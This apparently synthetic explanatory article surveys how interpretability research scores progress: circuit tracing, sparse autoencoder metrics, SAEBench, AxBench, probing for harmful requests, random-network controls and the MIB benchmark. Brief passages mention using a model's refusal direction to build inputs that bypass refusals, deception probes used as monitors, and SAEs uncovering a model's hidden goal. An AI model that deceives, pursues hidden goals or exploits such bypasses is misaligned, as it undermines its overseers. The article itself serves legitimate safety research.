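# Measuring Progress and Success in Neural Network Interpretability Research

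## What interpretability research tries to achieve and why its progress is hard to score

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers can read every number inside it and still be unable to say why it gave one answer rather than another.

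Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify the internal computations that cause a network's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that collects the views of researchers from several AI companies and universities, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. This definition requires both knowledge and usefulness, but either can occur without the other, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring progress.

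### The basic concepts, on one example

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It would give the same answer whether it worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or had memorised a similar sentence.

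As the model processes the prompt, each neuron multiplies the numbers coming in by its weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. The numbers that the network computes for one input are called activations. They change from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay fixed.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents a concept or property of the input, such as "Texas". Researchers usually treat the pattern as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call something a feature only if its activation predicts the concept and changing that activation changes the behaviour connected with the concept.

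Many neurons have no single meaning, which makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The same network has a neuron dedicated to detecting cars, which looks for windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car information across neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is called superposition. The network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. This is possible because a space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The network can keep two overlapping features apart as long as they rarely occur together.

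To get around superposition, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that approximates the work of Haiku's neurons with 30 million features, few of them active at once. They labelled features by reading the texts that activate them, then traced how the features affected one another. On the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital. The "Texas" features and this group together promote "Austin". A circuit is a set of parts and connections like this that is said to carry out one behaviour. The team also found a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

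A circuit drawn from a replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself. Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network's activations to see what changes. The team used a stronger version, pushing the "Dallas" features to negative values. The "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the team suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, which they had identified on a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

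A steering vector is a simpler tool for a similar purpose. It is a single direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, and it doesn't alter the network. For example, a researcher could label thousands of prompts by whether they involve Texas and train a probe to tell them apart. A good score would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to arrive at Austin. Interventions matter because they can test whether it does.

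### Three meanings of success

The most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer the network completely by breaking it into parts, describing what each part does and testing the descriptions until nothing important remains unexplained. The Dallas result is far from that. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they add that even the successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

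A more modest aim is to do a useful task better than a baseline, the simpler method that a new one must beat to show that it adds anything. Such tasks include catching harmful requests, removing dangerous knowledge from a model and finding the cause of an error. The baseline is often a black-box method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. Sharkey and colleagues consider a fair comparison with baselines, on real tasks that weren't chosen to favor the method, the highest standard for an interpretability tool. They found that such comparisons were relatively uncommon and that the tools were not consistently useful in them.

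Another goal is assurance, meaning grounds for believing that a model is safe. Assurance depends on claims that something is absent, which are much harder to support than claims that something has been found. One proposal, "enumerative safety", is to list every component of a network and check that none of them relates to, for example, bioweapons. This check is reliable only if the list is complete and accurate. Barez and colleagues therefore advise auditors to report that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 per cent of importance scores, rather than that no deception circuit exists.

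A result can meet one of these aims and fail another. The Dallas circuit helps explain the model's behaviour, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent and has a method that never raises false alarms but misses a dangerous computation four times in five. If the method finds nothing, the chance of danger falls only to about 8 per cent.

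A finding can also be useful without fully explaining a model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that one direction in the activations of chat models has a strong causal effect on whether they refuse harmful requests. Other researchers soon used it to build inputs that get past the refusal, which is valuable for testing safeguards. But Barez and colleagues point out that such a direction may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal. Similarly, a probe that cannot distinguish recognising deception from engaging in it may still be useful as a monitor, because it will flag the model's own deception along with the cases where the model only recognises it.

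A good explanation of a network can also have little practical use. Researchers have worked out in detail how a small network performs modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, but the network itself has no practical use. Sharkey and colleagues warn that if the field studies only such systems, it could accumulate true statements about network structure with little immediate practical benefit. Researchers might also, in principle, be able to assure safety without understanding the network at all. Barez and colleagues ask whether mechanistic research would still be necessary if another method could guarantee safety, and report that AI safety researchers have not agreed on whether it will become less necessary.

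### Why no natural score exists

An image classifier is easy to grade because people have already labelled the test images. The Dallas prompt also has a known correct output, but there is no answer key for the steps in between. Researchers can check an explanation of those steps against their experiments, but an explanation that agrees with the experiments could still be wrong.

Several explanations often fit the same experimental results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that drives the masculine form could be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or detecting men, which would not. Distinguishing the two requires an input that the training data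 doesn't contain, such as a male nurse.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates this problem, underspecification, from what it calls overdetermination, where a network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. If a researcher ablates one pathway, another may take over, and the researcher, seeing no change, might wrongly conclude that the ablated pathway did nothing. Collecting more of the same data solves neither problem. Addressing underspecification requires tighter limits on what counts as an acceptable explanation, while addressing overdetermination requires better-aimed interventions.

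Even careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues recount how Chughtai and colleagues explained in 2023 what small networks learn when they are trained on group operations, a family of algebraic tasks. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. Wu and colleagues then showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covers them. If explanations of networks this small need revising twice, an explanation of one behaviour in a commercial language model should be treated as provisional.

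A trained network may have learned any algorithm, so researchers have no known correct answer to test interpretability methods against. They can create one by setting a network's weights by hand or by compiling a known program into them. This makes the test fair, but the resulting network may not resemble the ones people care about.

Human judgement is a poor substitute for the missing answer key, because people find plausible stories convincing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain regions that appeared to track the emotions shown. The paper reports a similar result in BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. A probe on the network's activations for 300 sentences from film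 reviews predicted, with some accuracy, whether each sentence was positive or negative, although the network had learned nothing. This is probably because random processing preserves some trace of which words went in. Other studies have also found readable features in random networks.

It is sensible to run every method on a randomised copy of the network and see how much of the result remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly regards this as a low bar, since several different explanations may fit the network and also beat the random one. More broadly, it proposes that researchers stop looking for the one true algorithm and treat an explanation as a simplified model, to be judged by how well it serves a stated purpose. Before scoring an explanation, an evaluator would have to specify which questions about the network it should answer, how much each question counts, what form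 the explanation may take, and how to measure a wrong answer. Researchers who think that a network does run one particular algorithm will find this too permissive, but they also have no known correct answer to score explanations against.

Interpretability methods also have different aims, so researchers score them differently. They grade sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting features, partly on how well they reconstruct activations. They grade circuits on how much of a behaviour they reproduce, and steering vectors on how much they change the model's behaviour. All three can be used to steer a model, but their scores can't be converted into one another.

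### Attempts to organise evaluation

Progress in interpretability was already hard to score before today's language models. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it", and they classified other evaluation methods by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers measure whether doctors diagnose better with it, using the help they get from a human-written explanation as the baseline. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict what the model will output. Functionally grounded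 evaluation uses a formal proxy for quality instead of people, such as how few variables a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once human experiments had validated the proxy.

They left open which stand-ins track success on which real tasks. They suggested testing every method on every task and recording the results in a large table, which they acknowledged would be expensive. The question still matters because reconstruction scores and much of what shared benchmarks measure are functionally grounded, meaning that they rely on stand-ins instead of tests with people. The link to real use is usually their weak point.

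Three years later, Olah and colleagues still saw no shared sense of how to evaluate interpretability work. Some researchers wanted a benchmark, and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues preferred the standards of natural science, under which a claim about a circuit should predict what happens when someone edits the weights. They accepted that claims that can be tested this strictly cover very little of a network.

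By 2025, Sharkey and colleagues were describing progress along several axes instead of by a single measure. The first is the quality of the work, meaning how well a method divides a network into its natural parts and how deeply it describes them, from a bare correlation to a causal role. The others are how much of the network the analysis covers, the range of inputs over which it holds, and whether it explains how the mechanisms formed during training as well as the finished network. How far researchers must go along each axis depends on the goal. Monitoring for one kind of behaviour may need only a few components and a narrow range of inputs, whereas formal verification, a mathematical proof about behaviour, could require the full range. The Dallas study goes fairly deep on the first axis but covers very little on the others.

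In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still find no standard way to evaluate the field's methods. Besides the mismatch of aims, they list as problems hand-picked examples, missing baselines, results that depend on arbitrary settings, and a habit of rewarding explanations for being understandable without checking their faithfulness, that is, how closely they match what the network computes. They propose that researchers report on five dimensions together.

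| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the real effects of intervening? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do findings survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Overlap between features from separate runs |
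| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost when researchers ablate them |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

The measure of necessity shows both the appeal of the scheme and a difficulty with it. If *M* is the model's performance on a behaviour, then

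necessity = 1 − *M*(after ablation) / *M*(before ablation).

Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8, and ablating the "Texas" features cuts this to 0.2. Their necessity is 0.75. If the shortcut from Dallas compensates and the probability falls only to 0.6, their necessity drops to 0.25, even though the "Texas" features may have contributed just as much before the ablation. The score can be calculated exactly, but interpreting it as evidence about the mechanism depends on redundancy that the researcher may not know about.

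Barez and colleagues concede that their metrics are not the only reasonable ones, that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, that human studies are slow and subjective, and that a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. Testing all five dimensions could also require too many resources for large studies. They offer the framework as a starting point and leave open which criteria should take priority and whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

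## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction scores and tests of usefulness

Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. The most popular remedy of recent years has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The replacement model in the Dallas study is closely related to an SAE. Training an SAE involves measuring how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals. This gave researchers a score to improve, but it was much less clear whether a better score meant a better understanding of the model.

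### How an SAE works

Researchers usually train an SAE on one layer of a language model. For each token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, the layer produces a list of *d* numbers, *x*. The SAE processes this list in two steps:

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

The encoder, *E*, calculates how strongly each of the *n* features in the dictionary is present, where *n* is usually many times larger than *d*. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder, *D*, holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, *x̂*. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

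‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features. λ sets the trade-off between lower error and fewer active features. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so researchers label them afterwards, mostly by giving a language model the texts that activate them. Many papers call the dictionary entries "latents" because nobody has yet shown that each one represents a concept.

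As a side effect, the penalty pulls all the feature strengths towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* with a design called TopK. It keeps the *k* strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. The team, then at OpenAI, used it to train an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4.

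Neither accuracy nor sparsity is very useful alone. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, can reconstruct the activations perfectly by using about as many components as the layer has dimensions, but this leaves researchers with as many numbers to interpret as before. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature by having an entry for every possible activation, but such a dictionary would be completely uninformative.

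### The three standard scores

The usual measure of sparsity is the average number of active features per token, written *L*₀. Values between 20 and 200 are typical.

Variance explained measures reconstruction accuracy by comparing the SAE's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 50 and the SAE gives an error of 10, the SAE explains 80 per cent of the variance. The measure treats all variation alike, though some of it may affect the model's behaviour much more than the rest.

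Loss recovered is meant to deal with that problem. Researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations and measure how well it still predicts text. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. For comparison, they also ablate the layer by setting all its activations to zero. The score is

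loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with SAE) / (loss with ablation − original loss).

Suppose the loss is 3.0 in the original model, 10.0 with ablation and 3.2 with the SAE. Ablation raises the loss by 7.0, and the SAE recovers 6.8 of that, or 97 per cent.

This high score depends heavily on how much the ablation raises the loss. If it had raised the loss to 20.0, the same SAE would have scored almost 99 per cent. Zeroing a whole layer severely damages a language model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The remaining gap of 0.2 is also larger than it looks, because with natural logarithms it means the model's probability for the correct next token is about 18 per cent lower than before, on a geometric average.

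In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that their largest SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss by this measure. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a language model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A high recovery score can therefore hide a large drop in performance. The compute figure exaggerates the drop, because each further improvement in loss takes more computation than the last. It is still more informative than the recovery score, because it compares the damaged model with one that somebody might use, rather than with one that has stopped working.

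Larger dictionaries reduced the error, but Gao and colleagues could fit a curve to their results better by assuming that some error would remain however many features they added. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can capture. They also found that larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

### Counting features

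A dictionary's size is an even simpler measure, but it includes dead features. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of these were alive, meaning that they had activated at least once in 10 million tokens. In the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, only 7 per cent were dead, which leaves about 15 million alive, more than in the larger SAE.

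Even the number of live features is a poor measure of how many concepts a model has. Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones, so the count depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Paulo and Belrose (2025) also found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so the number of features in one SAE can't be treated as a full count of the model's concepts.

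### Comparing SAEs on more than reconstruction

By early 2025 there were many competing SAE designs, most of them justified by better reconstruction at a given sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether the designs that scored best on this measure were also better at anything else. They trained more than 200 SAEs, with seven designs and three dictionary sizes, on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them in eight ways. SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, whereas the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares them with other methods on shared tasks.

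One of the eight measures the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Another is automated interpretability, in which a language model reads texts that activate a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses that description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The rest check whether the features correspond to concepts researchers chose in advance.

For example, the "spurious correlation removal" test starts with a classifier that is meant to distinguish professors from nurses but has learned to rely on gender. Karvonen and colleagues ablate a few SAE features, typically 20, that seem to represent gender. If those features contain all the gender information and little else, the classifier should get better at recognising professions. Another test, RAVEL, measures whether the model can be made to place Paris in Japan while still identifying French as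 the language Parisians speak.

The benchmark also measures feature absorption, a fault caused directly by the pressure to be sparse. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate features for pigs and mammals must activate both whenever a text mentions a pig. If it instead learns "pig" and "mammal except pig", it needs to activate only one. The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity is better, but anyone who relies on the supposed mammal feature will miss the pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words beginning with S can work on 95 per cent of them and fail on an arbitrary 5 per cent. A safety monitor built on a feature like this would miss cases that the feature's label implies it covers.

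The designs ranked differently on different tests, and reconstruction scores alone would have misled a team about which design to choose and whether scaling up helped. Matryoshka, a design that learns broad and narrow features at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly worse than several rivals but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved in every design, but absorption got worse, and most designs also became worse at removing spurious correlations.

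Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient, and they advise against combining the eight scores into one because the weights would be arbitrary. Most of their other measures require labelled concepts, which cover a tiny part of what a language model represents. Matryoshka's advantage on spurious correlations didn't appear in the smaller model, perhaps because that model represents the concepts less well. Simpler methods also beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so a high-ranking SAE isn't necessarily the right tool.

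### Comparing SAEs with simple methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison directly in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained for its Gemma 2 language models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which expressed the concept. It also wrote about 72 harder test examples, including near misses that use a related word in a different sense. The team ran every method on two layers of each of two chat models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion.

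In the detection task, a method has to identify passages that contain the concept. The score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the steering task, a method has to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model gives the answer 0 to 2 points each for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, as when a method makes the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

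The averages over the four layers were as follows. A dash means that the method wasn't tested on that task.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
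| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations for passages with the concept, subtracts the average for passages without it, and uses the resulting direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model. It beat SAEs on both tasks. On the larger model, prompting was far better for steering than any other method tested.

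The results in the table suggest that poor labels caused most of the SAEs' deficit in detection, but not in steering. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and used the training examples to find the best feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often did contain a feature that tracked the concept. But choosing features this way made steering slightly worse, so a feature that detects a concept well isn't necessarily one that produces it. A method that merely counts words also scored 0.914 on detection. The concepts in the synthetic passages seem easy to identify from vocabulary, so the test provides little evidence about which method has found a concept inside the model.

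In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label SAE features, which brought steering on AxBench close to the level of LoRA. LoRA had originally scored almost four times as much as SAEs, so this large improvement is good evidence that the earlier test understated what the features could do. Jørgensen and Hansen call their result a partial rebuttal, which seems right, because LoRA was itself well behind prompting in the original comparison, and needing labelled examples removes some of the appeal of SAEs, which were supposed to find concepts without them. They also found that very high sparsity may not be necessary for steering, which casts doubt on the sparsity half of the standard trade-off.

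### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind researchers worked on SAEs for much of 2024 and published some of the most widely used ones. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the company's mechanistic interpretability team reported on their attempt to use SAEs for a practical task, detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised in ways the detector had not seen in training.

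They expected probes trained on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every number in a layer, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the training data that don't hold elsewhere. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter, such as danger or violence.

The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some harmful-looking text into innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The final test used different collections, jailbreaks and innocent requests, such as asking for synonyms of the key words. The training set had 4,046 examples, with another 1,014 for checking performance on similar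 data and 3,850 for the final test. The activations came from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model.

The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, scoring 1.0 on the training and familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, on the same scale as AxBench's detection score. No single SAE feature could fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 features could, and they also did well on the familiar data, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, where they had been expected to do especially well. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

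Another experiment suggests why. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so that it could use every feature at once. The probe scored only 0.002 points lower on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 lower with the SAE that had received extra training. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that hardly mattered on familiar data. Measuring the average reconstruction error on ordinary text would not have revealed this loss.

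The test could show that SAEs failed but not that they clearly succeeded, because the linear probe already scored 0.999 and SAEs could at best have matched it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, also objected to the reasoning behind the test. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he argued, a probe using a few of those concepts might not generalise better than one using everything. On this view, the experiment tested a theory about which classifiers generalise well and gave little evidence about the SAE's quality. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use.

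Smith and colleagues partly agree. They write that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should perform best, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. But they point out that people want to detect things like harmful intent, and that a method that can't isolate them is less useful whatever the reason. They also say this result alone would not have changed their plans. It came alongside AxBench, failed attempts to remove knowledge from models using SAEs, and another large study of probing.

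In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for situations where SAE probes might have an advantage. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, SAE probes rarely won, and did so mainly when the training labels were badly corrupted and perhaps when there was little data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on useful tasks, because newer SAEs had better reconstruction loss without a matching improvement in probing.

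The DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, reasoning that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. The team did not abandon SAEs, and it expected that some of their faults could be fixed, citing the progress that Matryoshka SAEs had made on absorption.

### What the DeepMind team learned from its scores, and what it still uses SAEs for

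Later in 2025, the team looked back on this work in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which set out a wider change of strategy. The team had hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable. In its first six months of work after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that popularised the method, it learned little about whether this was possible. It did show that SAEs could be scaled to frontier models, and it found designs that recovered more of the loss at the same sparsity.

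These improvements were hard to interpret. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody expected it. Without it, the team couldn't say how much error was acceptable, or what a smaller error would let people do that they couldn't do before. A rise from 97 to 98 per cent might mean that the SAE had captured an important concept, or only that it represented punctuation slightly better. Google DeepMind also reports that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so the error contains real concepts that the score doesn't identify.

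The team concluded that it would have made faster progress by testing SAEs on practical tasks from the start. The harmful-intent experiment tested a specific prediction, that sparse probes would generalise better, which turned out to be wrong. Even if the prediction was debatable, the researchers learned more from this result than they would have from another gain in reconstruction. The team's argument is persuasive for choosing between methods but weaker as a general rule, because a task can also be badly chosen, which was Marks's complaint.

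The team still considers SAEs valuable for discovery, when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, and gives three examples. SAEs helped researchers uncover a model's hidden goal. A closely related method revealed that a language model plans ahead. SAEs also helped researchers studying hallucination find features that seemed to show whether a model had information about a person or thing. When the researchers strengthened or weakened these features, the model would make up facts about something it had no information about, or respond that it didn't know the answer to a simple question. A supervised probe could have found the same features, but only if someone had already thought to look for them.

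SAEs can also help people find mistakes in data. While preparing the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless requests appeared to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which counted against SAEs. This cleanup probably made the ordinary linear probe look better than it would have otherwise.

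Even here the advantage over simpler methods is uncertain. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find accidental patterns and poor labels without SAEs, using simple methods such as running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages that score highest. Marks reports a similar surprise about a task like the one with professors and nurses. SAE features had made it possible to remove the influence of gender without any examples labelled by gender, which few other methods seemed able to do, but researchers later found that simply deleting gendered words worked well. Marks still thinks that interpretability could solve harder problems of this kind, where no suitable labelled data exists, but is less confident because of this result.

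The case for SAEs as a tool for discovery rests mostly on individual successes. These are real, but nobody has counted how often researchers look through a dictionary and find nothing, or how often they could have reached the same idea by reading the model's written reasoning. This makes the remaining claim for SAEs more modest and harder to evaluate than the original.

### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

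Automated interpretability, unlike reconstruction, tests whether features make sense, but its scores can be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high score under one widely used method, although it is far too broad. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual average gives every feature equal weight. An SAE could have a huge number of rare features that each respond to one pair of words, along with a few unreadable features that account for nearly all of its reconstruction. It would score very well, even though the features active on any real sentence would mostly make no sense. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting features by how often they are active.

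A more basic question is whether a readable feature reflects anything the model has learned. The same question arose in image recognition about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that the maps could still look plausible, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts. If a network that can't recognise birds produces much the same map of a bird's outline as a trained one, the outline probably comes from the picture rather than from anything the network learned.

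Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs. A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. The team used the Pythia family of models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
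- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

For each SAE, the team picked 100 features at random and had a language model describe them. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used a feature's description to judge whether the marks were in the right places.

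On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the control was close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar as well. Loss recovered was an exception, but it is meaningful only for the trained model, because a random network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations makes no difference.

As with the probe on a random BERT, the readable features may well come from the text. Most words are rare, so each passage contains only a few of the many possible words, and SAEs are designed to find this kind of sparse pattern. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights preserve this pattern and may even strengthen it. The SAE's features could then correctly describe the input text, and people could be mistaking them for a description of what the network does with it.

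The features did differ in a way that the standard scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas, whereas in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers call this measure preliminary, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models.

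SAEs have done better in other comparisons between trained and random networks. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that automated interpretability distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Heap and colleagues saw a wider gap in their smaller models. SAEs also extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one, perhaps because useful chess concepts, unlike words, aren't already present in the input. Because the result evidently varies, the control is worth rerunning for each new model and score.

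The question a comparison answers depends on what the random network has in common with the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several variants. Researchers can randomise just one part of the network to see whether that part is responsible for a finding, or use a partly trained version to see when during training the finding appeared. Such tests can take little computation. If the trained network were no different from 20 randomised copies, the probability of it beating all of them by chance would be at most 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

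If a method passes this test, its result depends on what the network learned, not just on the text and the network's general design. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since the model may not use the feature and the label may still be wrong. If a method fails, its features may still be meaningful, but researchers can't use the score as evidence for them and need other evidence, such as the results of intervening on the feature.

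### Randomising the SAE itself

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves parts of the SAE random, rather than randomising the language model, and compares it with a fully trained SAE. The partly random SAEs scored nearly as well, so most of their score didn't depend on having learned the dictionary properly. This result is more troubling than that of Heap and colleagues, whose random networks might have contained simple structure for an SAE to find.

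The paper also tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. The SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered fewer than one in ten of the true features. Artificial data may be harder or easier for an SAE than a language model's activations, so the figure shouldn't be applied to real models. But the result shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance in a set of activations with a dictionary that is mostly wrong.

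## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: comparing methods on shared tasks

Reconstruction scores can only compare one SAE with another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in *MIB* (2025) to compare methods that work in different ways. They acknowledge that any benchmark reflects a view of what matters to a field. In their view, interpretability methods should be able to locate a mechanism or a concept inside a network and confirm the location by intervening.

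MIB has two tracks. In circuit localization, a method has to find the parts of a model that carry out a task. In causal variable localization, it has to find where the model holds one particular value that the task requires. Both tracks use four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The shared tasks are:

- indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave an apple to" with "Mary";
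- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, with the answer given in the prompt;
- ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenging part.

The variable track adds RAVEL, the city-attribute test that SAEBench also uses. MIB includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75 per cent of the answers right. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the official scores come from a private test set.

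### How MIB scores a circuit

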